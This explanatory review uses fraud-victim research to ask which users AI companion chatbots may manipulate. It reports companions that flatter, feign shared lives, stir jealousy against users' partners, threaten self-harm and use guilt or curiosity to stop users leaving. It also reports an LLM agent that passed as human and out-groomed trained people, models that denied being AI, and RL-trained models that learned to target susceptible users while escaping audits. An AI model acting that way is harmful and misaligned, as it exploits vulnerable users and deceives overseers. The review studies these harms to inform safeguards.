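# Which users are most vulnerable to manipulative AI companions: what research on fraud victims shows

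## What are AI companions and relationship fraud, and what makes a person vulnerable?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. In relationship fraud, a criminal poses as a lover, friend or relative to get money. Unlike relationship fraud, a companion app is lawful, and most of its users know that they are talking to a machine. But in both cases, someone else makes money from a person's attachment.

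Criminologists and researchers on ageing have studied for decades who loses money to fraud and why. There is far less research on who comes to harm using AI companions, so the fraud research may help show which users are most vulnerable to manipulation. Manipulation here means influence that serves the influencer and works on a person's emotions or weaknesses instead of giving reasons. How well the fraud research applies depends on what counts as a loss and on what researchers measured when they called a group vulnerable.

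### AI companions, their users and their income

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines a companion chatbot by its persistent character and continuing relationship with the user. A general assistant, by contrast, answers a question and the session ends. Dedicated companions include Replika; Character.AI, whose users choose among thousands of characters; and ElliQ, a talking device for older people. But someone who talks to a general assistant every evening about a divorce is also using it as a companion, whatever its maker intended.

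Social networks also host companion characters. In 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, was fatally injured on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that he believed was a real woman. The chatbot had sent him an address and repeated assurances that it was real. A stroke years earlier had reduced his ability to focus. The leaders of the US Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) cited his death in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to look at older users.

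Nobody has a firm count of people who use AI for company. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated in January 2026 that companion apps had 52 million users, according to the newsletter article *The companion question*. General AI systems reach at least 700 million people a week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. If one in ten of those people used a general system for company, they would outnumber the users of companion apps.

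Figures by age are less reliable. *The companion question* puts people over 65 at less than one per cent of companion-app users, but it took that share from another newsletter, which relied on market trackers' estimates from 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that state attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts on Character.AI, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The whole service had only about 12 million users in October 2026, according to iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość* (2026), so the account totals don't show how many people use it.

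Older people may well encounter AI companionship mainly through general assistants, which counts of companion app users miss. The senators' letter cites a poll in which about 55% of Americans aged 50 and over had used AI by text or speech, but the figure does not separate companionship from other uses. The FTC's inquiry into companion products will not help much as it stands, because the agency asked companies to split young users into several age groups but to put everyone aged 25 or over into one.

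Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. Character.AI's maker went bankrupt, and its chief executive had to describe the company's finances to a court. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported on that declaration, and *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the numbers. Subscription income peaked at $2.8 million a month and at times fell below $1 million. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but total income peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone had cost $10 million a month in 2025. Advertising brings in more money the longer people stay, and subscriptions bring in money until they leave, so a company has a financial reason to prolong the relationship whether or not it does the user good.

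Researchers gathered much of what they know about companion users on Character.AI, so changes to the platform affect how well that evidence applies. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Earlier that year it had settled several lawsuits accusing the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. On 2 December it named the winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a weeks-old company backed by an investment firm, which bid over $32 million. Existing users will keep their characters and chat histories, but no accounts of under-18 users will pass to the buyer, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and 42 attorneys general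 moved in November to block it. If it goes through, the platform will officially have no users under 18, whereas the service described in the existing studies had a great many teenage users.

### Romance scams, romance-baiting and elder fraud

In a romance scam, a criminal fakes a romantic relationship, usually online, to get money. Romance-baiting adds a fake investment. The victim puts money into a sham trading platform and watches invented profits grow. When the victim tries to withdraw them, the criminal demands invented taxes and fees. Romance-baiting is often called "pig butchering", a name many researchers avoid.

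Elder fraud is fraud by strangers against older people, usually those aged 60 or over. Most researchers, including DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, distinguish it from financial abuse by relatives and other trusted people. Much elder fraud is mass-marketing fraud, in which strangers contact many people at once by mail, telephone or the internet.

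The newest official American figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People aged 60 or over reported losing $7.748 billion in 2025, in 201,266 complaints. That is 59% more than the nearly $4.9 billion given for 2024 in the senators' letter. The average loss fell from $83,000 for 2024 in the letter to $38,500 for 2025 in the new report, almost certainly because the method of calculating it changed. The new average is the total divided by all complaints, and the same calculation for 2024 gives about $33,000.

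The center received 23,159 complaints in 2025 of what the FBI calls confidence and romance fraud, with losses of $929 million. People aged 60 or over made 44% of those complaints and lost 63% of the money. The category doesn't match romance scams exactly. It includes the "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, and omits an unknown number of romance-baiting cases, because analysts give each complaint a single crime type and can file these under investment fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims $7.2 billion, and the FBI does not separate the cases that began with a courtship from those that began with an advertisement. So $929 million probably understates the losses from all fraud that uses a faked romance, but nobody can tell from these data by how much.

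### Five steps at which a person can be vulnerable

Calling older or lonely people "vulnerable to fraud" conflates several things. The first is exposure, or how often a person encounters the scam or product. Someone who opens all their mail and answers every unknown call encounters more scams than someone who does neither.

An offender may also single a person out. DeLiema and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used automated messages to bait online scammers, who preferred to engage with an invented older widow over younger personas. A scammer only has to believe that someone is vulnerable or has savings to single them out, whether or not the belief is true.

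If the person then responds, they may suffer a loss, and its size depends partly on how much they had. Besides any money, victims of relationship fraud lose a partner they believed in. With AI companions, money is usually the smaller part of the loss. Character.AI's income in its best month came to less than fifty cents per user, spread over 12 million users, while the FBI's romance fraud figures work out at about $40,000 per complaint. An average can hide a few heavy spenders, but any serious harm to most companion users must involve their mental health, their time or their other relationships rather than their money.

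Some people are defrauded more than once. US postal inspectors intercept letters in which victims mail money to fraudsters. In one batch, DeLiema and colleagues found 16,903 usable return addresses, of which only 2,857 were unique, or about six payments per address. Criminals also return to earlier victims with "recovery scams", which offer to get the lost money back for a fee. The FBI counted 10,516 complaints about these in 2025.

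A group can be more vulnerable at one step and less vulnerable at another. In sextortion, for example, a criminal threatens to publish someone's intimate pictures unless the person pays or sends more. In 2025, Americans in their twenties made 22,061 complaints about it to the FBI and reported losing $7.3 million, about $330 a complaint. People aged 60 or over made 6,121 complaints and reported losing $14.9 million, about $2,400 a complaint. The younger group was much more likely to report an attempt, but the older group lost about seven times as much per complaint. Keeping criminals from reaching people would therefore mostly help the younger group, while limiting large payments would mostly help the older one. This comparison measures harm only in money, though, and for a twenty-year-old the fear and shame may be the greater harm.

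Most people who use AI companions seek them out, so research needs to distinguish the causes of exposure from the causes of harm. A trait common among users, such as loneliness, may explain why they downloaded the app without predicting which of them come to harm.

### Routine activity theory

Criminologists often organise these steps with routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson introduced in 1979 to explain crime patterns in the United States. According to the theory, crime happens where a motivated offender meets a suitable target with no capable guardian present. In the version DeLiema and colleagues use, a target is suitable if it is valuable, visible, accessible and vulnerable. A retired homeowner with savings who enters every prize draw is valuable, visible and accessible, but may not be vulnerable.

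A capable guardian is any person or safeguard that could prevent the crime, such as a relative who asks about a bank transfer, a clerk who delays it, or a call blocker. Scammers try to remove guardians by persuading victims to keep the relationship secret and to lie to bank staff about what a payment is for.

The theory focuses on habits and circumstances, which are easier to change than age or personality. Its weakness is its flexibility. Loneliness can count as part of what makes someone a suitable target or as a sign that guardians are missing, so a link between loneliness and fraud fits the theory either way. Predictions about specific habits and about whether people have company are easier to prove wrong, and when DeLiema and colleagues tested some of them on known victims, the results were mixed.

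AI companions fit the theory poorly in another way, because the company that runs one is not an offender in the criminal sense and has an ordinary business interest in keeping users. The idea of guardianship applies more easily, since a parent or a friend can notice that a person has withdrawn into an app. But the conversations are private, and the company, which is best placed to see trouble in them, makes money when they continue.

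### Why the data sources disagree

Complaint data cover the whole country and record real losses, but only from people who complain. The FBI notes that shame, fear and confusion often keep sextortion victims from reporting, and victims of a faked romance have similar reasons to stay silent. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, over seven times the losses reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That estimate is scaled up from the FBI's numbers, so it is mainly useful as an indication of how much goes unreported.

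Underreporting makes it harder to tell who is vulnerable, because there is no reason to expect every group to underreport equally. Age is also optional on the FBI's form, and 16% of its online fraud complaints omit it. Changes in reporting or recording can be much larger than changes in crime. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, and it is hard to believe that actual phishing rose seventeenfold in two years. Most importantly, complaint files have no comparison group of people who encountered the same scams and ignored them.

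Victim surveys provide that comparison by sampling the general public. A review of such research, which DeLiema and colleagues cite, found that about 5.4% of older adults fall victim to mass-marketing fraud each year. Among the roughly 80 million Americans aged 60 or over, that would mean more than four million victims, about twenty times the number of complaints the FBI received from this age group about all types of internet crime. The true rate is probably higher, because some victims don't know they were defrauded, others won't admit it to an interviewer, and the people most at risk may be the least likely to take part.

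DeLiema and colleagues avoided part of this problem by writing to the addresses from the intercepted mail. Only 23% of the households completed the survey, and 35% of those reported no fraud in the past year. Some respondents may have denied or forgotten it. For others, the fraud may have happened more than a year earlier, since the inspectors had identified some of the addresses two years before, or it may have happened to someone else in the household, since anyone there could fill in the form. A sample of victims can also show only how people who fall for many scams differ from people who fall for few, not how victims differ from everyone else.

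In experiments, researchers can control exposure by sending everyone the same bait. In one phishing experiment that DeLiema and colleagues describe, people responded most to messages promising a Walmart gift card or an iPhone. But participants lose nothing, and no ethics board would let researchers spend months building a romantic relationship with someone and then take their savings. Experiments therefore reveal more about the first click or reply than about the long period afterward when attachment forms, which is the part of a romance scam that most resembles life with an AI companion.

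## How do romance scams work, and what do AI companions do that is similar?

Most of what researchers know about the months of courtship in a romance scam comes from victims' memories. In *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed twenty people who had fallen for a fake online partner and arranged their accounts into stages. The interviews typically lasted three to five hours. Sixteen of the people had lost money, from £300 to £240,000. The other four had lost none but still felt like victims. The relationships had lasted between a couple of months and three years.

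Some interviewees came through Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency, and others volunteered after answering an earlier survey. All of them had taken the fake partner seriously, so their accounts can't show how many people break off contact at each stage. But the accounts show the order in which scammers work, and which techniques create attachment and which exploit it to get money. An AI companion can resemble a scammer in how it creates attachment without resembling one in how it gets money.

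### Whitty's stages

All twenty victims had hoped to find an ideal partner online, and the scammer's profile seemed to offer one. Women usually saw profiles of a successful businessman or an army officer, often a widower with a child. Heterosexual men saw profiles of a poor student or a nurse, with photographs stolen from a model. The age gap was often large, but victims seldom found this odd.

Whitty calls the next stage grooming, by analogy with the way sexual offenders win a child's trust. The scammer declares love very early, moves the conversation off the dating site and claims to be abroad to explain why the couple cannot meet. The victims exchanged emails and instant messages for months, often every morning and evening, whereas ordinary online daters tend to meet within weeks, before they know much about each other. Many victims confided things they had told nobody else. They also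 kept rereading the messages. One woman, who chatted for two hours every night and woke to an email every morning, said she felt completely addicted. Whitty draws here on Walther's theory that text can produce "hyperpersonal" relationships, more intimate than face-to-face ones, because the sender shows only an attractive side and the reader idealises the rest.

Towards the end of the grooming, many scammers test the victim by asking for a gift or a small sum. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. People who have agreed to something small tend to agree to something bigger because they want to act consistently. If the victim refuses, the scammer may go back to courtship, or make a very large request and then a moderate one that looks reasonable beside it. For example, one scammer asked for £2,000 for an air fare, then settled for £1,000.

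Other scammers go straight to a crisis. The invented partner has had a car accident, or must pay to release a parcel before a deadline. A crisis leaves little time to check the story, and refusing means abandoning someone in trouble. One woman sent more than £90,000 over a weekend after about a month of courtship. Some scammers also threatened to end the relationship if the money did not come.

Whitty thinks near-wins help keep victims paying. A gambler who sees three lemons and an orange on a slot machine has lost, but seems to have come close and plays again. In the scam, the victim pays for a flight, and the supposed partner then claims to have had an accident on the way to the airport. One woman dressed up and took a taxi to the airport to meet a man who never arrived. After each failure, one more payment seems enough to bring the couple together, and the more a victim has paid, the harder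 it is to stop. Some victims suspected fraud but paid anyway in case they were wrong.

When victims had no money left, a few scammers pressed them to perform sexual acts on webcam, and some used the recordings to blackmail them. More often, another scam followed, and one man had fallen for more than forty.

### The double hit and the return to the scam

Victims who learn the truth lose their money and their partner at once, which Whitty and Tom Buchanan call the "double hit" in *The Online dating romance scam*, their paper on the psychological effects. Many of the people they interviewed found losing the relationship far worse than losing the money, and several described it as a death, according to Global Dating Insights' *From Academia*. Medical Xpress' *Victims of online dating scams feel doubly traumatized* (2012) reports Whitty's judgment that the trauma is worse than that of any other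 scam, but interviews with romance scam victims alone cannot establish that. Open University's *The psychology of cybercrime* notes from a survey by the same two researchers that victims differ widely in how much distress they report.

Whitty found that most of the victims who learned of the fraud from the police went back to the same scammer or became involved with a new one. The double hit helps to explain this. Believing the police meant giving up the partner, so victims had a strong motive to think the police were mistaken. Whitty attributes their behavior to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one of them away.

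Many of these victims took the precaution of asking for evidence, and the scammers sent boarding passes or letters with stolen official logos. When one woman wondered why an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline, the scammer made up a story about a Nigerian ambassador. Most victims had heard a friend or relative call the relationship a fraud, but dismissed the warning.

Scammers also have stories ready for victims who discover the fraud. Some run recovery scams, for example by posing as West African police who want a couple of thousand pounds to release the stolen money. Others admit the fraud but claim they then fell in love with the victim, which allows the victim to accept the evidence and still continue the relationship.

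Whitty and Buchanan's original research report, part of which is republished on the SCARS Institute's website about romance scams, describes victims who found it very hard to let go even when they believed they had been scammed. This suggests that knowing an AI companion is software may not fully protect people from becoming attached to it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the victims became attached while they still believed the partner was real.

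### How companions win attachment

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also chose screenshots of their chats to fit diary prompts such as "a bedtime conversation". Six of the 16 had formed the relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

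Like the scam victims Whitty studied, companion users start with an ideal partner, but they help create that partner. Many products let them choose the character's background, personality, face and voice, so nobody has to guess what they find attractive.

The conversations that followed had much in common with grooming. Several companions escalated the relationship. One wrote an essay for a user and thanked "my human partner" at the end, and the romance began when she asked what that meant. Companions also often flattered users and invented common ground. One woman said she gave up easily when things got hard. Her companion told her that retreating was "a very smart thing to do", and she came to seek its judgement more often. An autistic participant's companion claimed that it was autistic too and that its family hated it. Whitty's scammers similarly claimed to share their victims' hobbies.

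A scammer has to work to become part of the victim's day, whereas a companion is available at any hour and may send the first message. Some companions also claimed to have a life outside the chat. One participant, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photograph of the place, and it recommended a restaurant it claimed to know from an earlier business trip. She knew the story was invented but still felt less lonely. Another participant asked her companion whether it would look for her if it ever came into the real world. It promised to, and she concluded that it probably did love her.

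Companions sometimes undermined the people who might have acted as capable guardians. When one participant's parents did not support her going to a concert, the companion suggested that they did not understand her and promised to stand by her even if others didn't. Another participant's companion reacted so jealously to her boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend". While she was visiting him, she got phone notifications asking why she was with someone else. But when a third participant said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion encouraged her, while adding that it would always be there.

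Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour *relationship-based deceptive patterns*. They define these as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and against their own. The word "patterns" comes from research on websites, where a deceptive pattern might be a pop-up that makes people feel guilty for declining an offer.

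The study shows that these things happen, but it cannot show how often, because some participants had posted publicly about their relationships and they chose which excerpts to share. Chat excerpts also cannot show what a company intended. A model may flatter people because its general training rewarded agreeable answers, even if nobody at the company planned for it to seduce users. The effect on a user who already has little social contact could be the same either way, but the remedy would be different.

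### Needs, quarrels and paywalls

Scammers use a crisis to demand money, while the companions in Chen and Hiniker's study mostly demanded attention. When one participant mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it was afraid he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant woke up and told her companion that she loved it, and it asked her over and over whether she meant it.

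The most extreme case involved a Character.AI user whose companion had called her an idiot and told her what to wear. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She was frightened, although she knew it was not a person, and says she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill figure from a book. The threat may therefore have been faithful to the role, but the company had put no effective limit on what the role could include.

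One participant described something close to a near-win. Her companion would pick a quarrel and "block" her, and winning it back took so many messages that she quickly used up her free daily allowance and had to pay for more. Like the partner's arrival at the airport, the reconciliation was always a little further off, and reaching it cost money. Her account does not prove that the company planned this, because a temperamental character and an ordinary message limit would produce the same result and earn the company the same fee.

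Some users also came back after trying to leave, as Whitty's victims did. One meant to give up the Kindroid app but returned because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. Another decided after an exam that she no longer needed her companion, but its farewell made her doubt whether to delete the app. Returning to an app isn't harmful in itself, but both users had decided to stop, and something in the app weakened their resolve.

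### What happens when a user says goodbye

Researchers have the firmest numbers on what users do when they leave a conversation. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues found that between 11% and 20% of companion users, depending on the data set, say an explicit goodbye before they log off, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). On some apps, more than half do so after long conversations. When a user says goodbye, a company that earns money from engagement can tell that the user is about to leave.

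De Freitas and colleagues audited how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. They had a GPT model play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, or 1,200 times in total. The "real farewells" in the paper's abstract are therefore real app replies to a simulated user. The share of replies that were manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and well-being, produced none.

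An early version of the paper reported that 43% of replies overall were manipulative. The later figure is 37.4%, which matches the app-by-app total of 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 on the five apps that produced any. Including Flourish, which produced none, lowers the share to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but one app is not enough to show that its focus on well-being is the reason.

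The researchers then tested the tactics on people, in experiments that they say included about 3,300 American adults. In the main experiment, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. Each received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, other participants read a similar exchange and answered questions that included how likely they would be to stop using the app.

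| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
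| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The audit also found a few replies that ignored the goodbye, and some that combined two tactics. The most effective tactic was the hint, for example that the companion wanted to say one more thing. The widely reported finding that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14-fold" comes from this tactic. In absolute terms, participants stayed about 80 seconds longer. Even if the hint worked every day for a year, it would take up about eight hours, so the lost time alone is a small harm. The greater worry is that a company can keep people chatting after they meant to stop, without their noticing or minding. Restraining the user and claiming to be hurt made people want to quit the app, but hinting did not.

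Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages that people sent in reply to the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". The tactics therefore fit the definition of manipulation used here, because they served the app and gave the user no good reason to stay.

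As the researchers expected, guilt explained none of the effect, because people seldom feel guilty towards someone they met fifteen minutes ago. A person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might well feel guilty, but the experiments cannot show how strongly that guilt would affect them. The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but both are short periods. Long-term users may also get used to such replies and ignore them.

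None of the experiments recruited vulnerable people. The participants came from an online research panel, and their average age was in the forties. De Freitas told the Gazette that nobody should feel immune, and the results support that, but they do not show who is least able to resist. A more recent summary of the work, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intention to manipulate them. Users who find it harder to recognise manipulation, perhaps because of a cognitive impairment, might lack this defence. Researchers could test that possibility by repeating the experiment with those users.

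### A language model in the scammer's place

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) directly compared a language model with human operators at grooming targets. They first interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only found targets and built trust by text. Senior staff then took over for the investment fraud. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated courtship, because trafficked workers still cost less than the software.

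In the experiment, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners whom they believed to be human. One was a person recruited from a university and trained for six hours in scammers' methods. The other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which sent short messages with small typing errors and plausible delays. Both followed the same general plan and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) installed it for the language model, and about four (18%) did for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the model (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance) and sent it 70 to 80% of all their messages.

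The experiment was small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled had dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and the productivity tool may have been more appealing. The recruits were also not real scammers, who have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The experiment therefore shows that a model could outdo briefly trained amateurs at winning trust. Both models are far behind today's, so a current one would probably do better.

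Participants believed that they were talking to a person, which most companion users do not. But they praised the model for qualities that companion apps sell. One called it a very good listener, and another found the company "almost addictive". The underlying models belong to the same families as the ChatGPT and Claude partners in Chen and Hiniker's study. Believing that a partner is human may well add to trust, but much of the trust seems to come from attentive replies at any hour, which a companion can provide without hiding that it is an AI.

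Some participants suspected during the week that they were talking to a machine, but accepted its excuses much as Whitty's victims had accepted excuses. When the model forgot a name, it only had to apologize for being forgetful. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. In a separate test, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic denied being AI every time an interviewer asked, because their instructions were to pass as human.

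Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three automatic moderation tools, and none of the tools identified any of them as a scam. Each message was friendly, and the harm came from where the conversation was leading. A filter that judged one message at a time would have trouble catching manipulation by an AI companion for the same reason.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

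Romance-baiting gangs select their victims. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had to find out a target's job, family, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. They dropped people who had little money or kept expressing doubts, because courting a target takes weeks of a worker's time. A companion company doesn't have that reason to turn anyone away, but its model could still learn to treat susceptible users differently.

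In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The reward was approval from simulated users, standing in for the thumbs-up button in a chat window. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else.

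An AI companion can learn to target the users who respond well to manipulation, even if no one intends this. Suppose a manipulative reply pleases two users in a hundred and annoys the rest. Sending it to everyone would lower the model's overall approval, but sending it only to those two would raise it. Training on user approval therefore rewards the model for using any clue in the conversation that distinguishes them. Companion users give many such clues because they talk about their loneliness, quarrels and health.

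If a commercial companion behaved this way, the usual checks could easily miss it. The audit of farewells used a bland simulated user who left after a few exchanges. Such a test measures how an app treats people in general, so it would not detect an app that manipulated only users who seemed desperate. Averaging over all users would also hide the problem. To find it, testers would have to pose as vulnerable people and compare the replies they get with those other users get.

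Williams and Carroll simulated their users and decided in advance which ones were susceptible. Real users' vulnerability may be harder to detect from text, and it changes from week to week. The experiment is evidence about what training on user approval can produce, but not about whether any companion on the market behaves this way. A company that rewarded its model for long conversations would create a similar incentive, perhaps a stronger one, since people can stay in conversations they would never rate highly.

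Later work has turned to measuring manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines cues to look for in a model's messages, including false urgency, appeals to guilt and attempts to make users doubt the people around them. False urgency is central to the scammer's crisis but rare in Chen and Hiniker's examples, while guilt and doubt about others appear in both romance scams and relationships with AI companions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) focuses on measuring and detecting manipulation that targets a user's vulnerabilities.

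### How a companion differs from a scammer

Criminals lie deliberately in romance scams, but possibly nobody at an AI companion company chose the manipulative messages its product sends. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the farewells they recorded came from developers' instructions or emerged in training. The incentives also differ. A scammer can ruin a victim because the relationship is worthless to the scammer once the money is gone, whereas a subscription business needs customers who can keep paying each month. Clumsier tactics drive those customers away, so the company has a reason to avoid threats and angry outbursts, but not to give up gentle hints that users don't resent.

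A scam also depends on a secret, and exposing it at least gives the victim a chance to escape. Most companion users already know they are talking to software. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew it was virtual, but he still felt it existed, so reminding him that it was software would have told him nothing new. Some users do believe the companion is a person, as did the man who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, and they are deceived in much the same way as scam victims.

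Companion users mostly lose time rather than money, and some consider the fees fair. The autistic participant paid $40 and thought it worthwhile for his mental health. Users may also come to depend on the companion for comfort, known as emotional reliance, and turn less to people who could help them in other ways. They also disclose a lot of private information. Scammers use such information to choose the next lie or to blackmail the victim, whereas companion companies store it and may transfer it to a new owner, as will happen with Character.AI's chat histories if the court approves the company's sale.

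These losses build up slowly, and no police officer or bank clerk tells the user about them. A scam victim who accepts the truth can name the day they learned the relationship was false and add up what they lost. Someone who has spent three years with a companion may find it hard to say whether the evenings were a comfort or a substitute for something better, and two people with identical chat histories could reasonably give different answers.

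## Who falls for romance scams?

Victims' accounts show how a scammer won them over, but researchers have to compare victims with people who have never lost money to a romance scam to learn why the same approach fails with most people. *Do You Love Me?* (Whitty, 2018) compared the two groups using a panel of 11,780 people in the United Kingdom and found that the typical victim was middle-aged, well educated and impulsive. Other studies contradict parts of this description, and some of these traits may simply be common among people who use dating sites.

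### Whitty's panel study

The survey company Qualtrics recruited 12,060 people from its paid online panel. Whitty dropped those who rushed, answered twice or failed attention checks. That left 10,723 people who had never fallen for mass-marketing fraud and 1,057 who had, 200 of them for a romance scam. Whitty compared these 200 with the 10,723 non-victims and left out victims of other frauds, who might share some of the same traits.

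The participants filled in personality questionnaires, and Whitty used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic relates to the chance of being a victim while holding the others constant. The results supported five of eleven predictions, were the opposite of what was predicted for two, and showed no significant difference for the other four.

| Characteristic | Prediction about victims | Result | Whitty's reasoning |
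|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Middle-aged | Middle-aged | They have more money to spend, or more of them look for partners on dating sites |
| Sex | Women | Women | An Australian study had found more women among scam victims |
| Education | Less | More | Educated people may use dating sites more, or be too sure that they can spot a scam |
| Impulsivity | Higher | Higher urgency and sensation seeking | Scammers demand quick payment and tell fantastical stories |
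| Addictive disposition | Higher | Higher | Victims find it hard to pull away once they are in the story |
| Trust in others | Higher | Higher | Victims in interviews called themselves naive and trusting |
| Kindness | Higher | Lower | Less kind people may have fewer friends to check a profile, or the scam may have cut them off from others |
| Trustworthiness, greed, belief in luck or fate, ignorance of cybersecurity | Higher | No significant difference | – |

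Urgency is the tendency to act rashly when feeling strong emotions, and sensation seeking is the desire for new and intense experiences, even risky ones. Addictive disposition is scored from 32 yes-or-no questions about personality, so a high score doesn't mean someone is addicted. Whitty included this measure because victims had reminded her of gamblers chasing near-wins.

The paper's abstract describes victims as "more trustworthy", but this should almost certainly be "more trusting". Trustworthiness, which means that other people can rely on you, is among the four characteristics that made no significant difference, while victims were more trusting of others, as predicted.

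Together the characteristics gave a Nagelkerke R² of 0.354, on a scale from 0 (no help in predicting who is a victim) to 1 (perfect prediction). The model therefore separates victims from non-victims much better than chance, but it would be poor at picking out individuals, because only 1.8% of the people compared were romance scam victims. If a dating site warned the tenth of its members with the highest scores, and that tenth included half of all future victims, about nine in ten of those warned would never have fallen for a scam.

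The percentages for sex and age are also hard to interpret without knowing the make-up of the panel. Women made up 60% of the romance scam victims, but they were 63% of the whole panel, according to Whitty's *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood* (2019), which analyses the same 11,780 people. Women were therefore slightly less likely than men to have fallen for a romance scam, and were the higher-risk group only after the model adjusted for the other characteristics.

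The evidence on age is stronger. Of the victims, 21% were aged 18 to 34, 63% were 35 to 54, and 16% were 55 or over. The panel's average age was 48.5, with a standard deviation of 16.3 years. If the ages followed a bell curve, about 45% of the panel would have been 35 to 54 and about 35% older. On that estimate, panel members aged 35 to 54 were about three times as likely as older members to have fallen for a romance scam.

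Most of the other traits are not specific to romance. When Whitty analysed the victims of all kinds of online fraud together, they too scored higher on urgency, sensation seeking and addictive disposition, and had more education. Age was different, because the odds of having fallen for any online fraud kept rising by about 2% with each year of age. None of the personality traits distinguished the 329 people who had fallen for several frauds from the 728 who had fallen for one. Repeat victims may differ from one-time victims more in their circumstances, or in how often criminals come back to them, than in their character.

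### Idealising a partner

In *The Online dating romance scam*, Buchanan and Whitty surveyed only people who had used dating sites, because people who avoid those sites are unlikely to meet a romance scammer there, whatever their personality. Their interview study of the double hit is a separate paper with the same main title.

For the first sample, a European matchmaking company emailed more than 250,000 active members of its British sites. Only 853 completed the questionnaire, which was described as a survey about online dating in general. Scammers had fooled 137 of them, but only about 20 had lost money. The second sample came from a volunteer-run website for romance scam victims, and most of its 397 members lived in the United States. The analysis covered 325 people who had been fooled, including 211 who had lost money, and just 42 who had not been fooled.

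Buchanan and Whitty tested loneliness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, sensation seeking and romantic beliefs. In both samples, only romantic beliefs distinguished the people scammers had fooled. The relevant part of the scale was idealisation, which measures how strongly people agree, for example, that the relationship with their "true love" will be nearly perfect. Someone who expects this may overlook or explain away oddities in a scammer's story.

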